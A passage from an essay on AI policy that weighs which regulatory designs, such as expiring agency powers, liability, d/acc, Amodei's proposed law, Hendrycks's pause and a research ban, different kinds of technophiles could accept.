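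Congress could reduce this danger by having the agency's powers expire after, say, three years unless Congress voted to renew them, and by requiring the agency to say in advance what evidence would unblock a model. But people who fear extinction will not want the protection to lapse because of a deadlocked vote. As a compromise, each block on a model could expire unless the agency justified it again, while the requirement to test models remained.

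### Which technophile could accept which design?

A technophile who judges technology by its results can accept any of the designs, including the research ban, if it reduces the danger enough to justify the lost benefits. Altman's statement about loving people more than acceleration fits this outlook. They would start with defensive technology and liability, which sacrifice the fewest benefits, and would support Hendrycks's pause if the risk from the next large training runs was high and the time gained was likely to be useful.

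Someone who relies on the record of false alarms will be comfortable with liability, d/acc and fine-grained relinquishment, and might accept Amodei's law if its thresholds came from observed failures. Hanson stops at modest liability because he doesn't think AI differs enough from earlier changes to need more. A technophile who has the same presumption but thinks the danger is greater could support a pause with a review date, but would find an indefinite pause much harder to accept.

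People who value progress for its own sake have most reason to favour limits that rise over time, since OpenAI's plan treats superintelligence as something to reach carefully. Those who regard AIs as humanity's descendants might also accept limits. One reader of Hanson's post at Overcoming Bias agreed that AIs will be our descendants, but replied that people don't let children drive until they are mature enough to drive safely. A ban on research is the hardest restriction for this group to accept, because it forbids the discovery they value.

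The choice is less obvious for technophiles who care most about freedom. Amodei's law would let officials decide which companies may build the most powerful AI, and those companies could then become even more powerful. Hendrycks's pause sounds stricter, but it would treat all developers of large models alike, at least until someone added exceptions. The people Buterin polled preferred a delay for everyone to a monopoly for a few. Anyone who agrees with them might therefore find the pause easier to accept, provided that it bound governments too.
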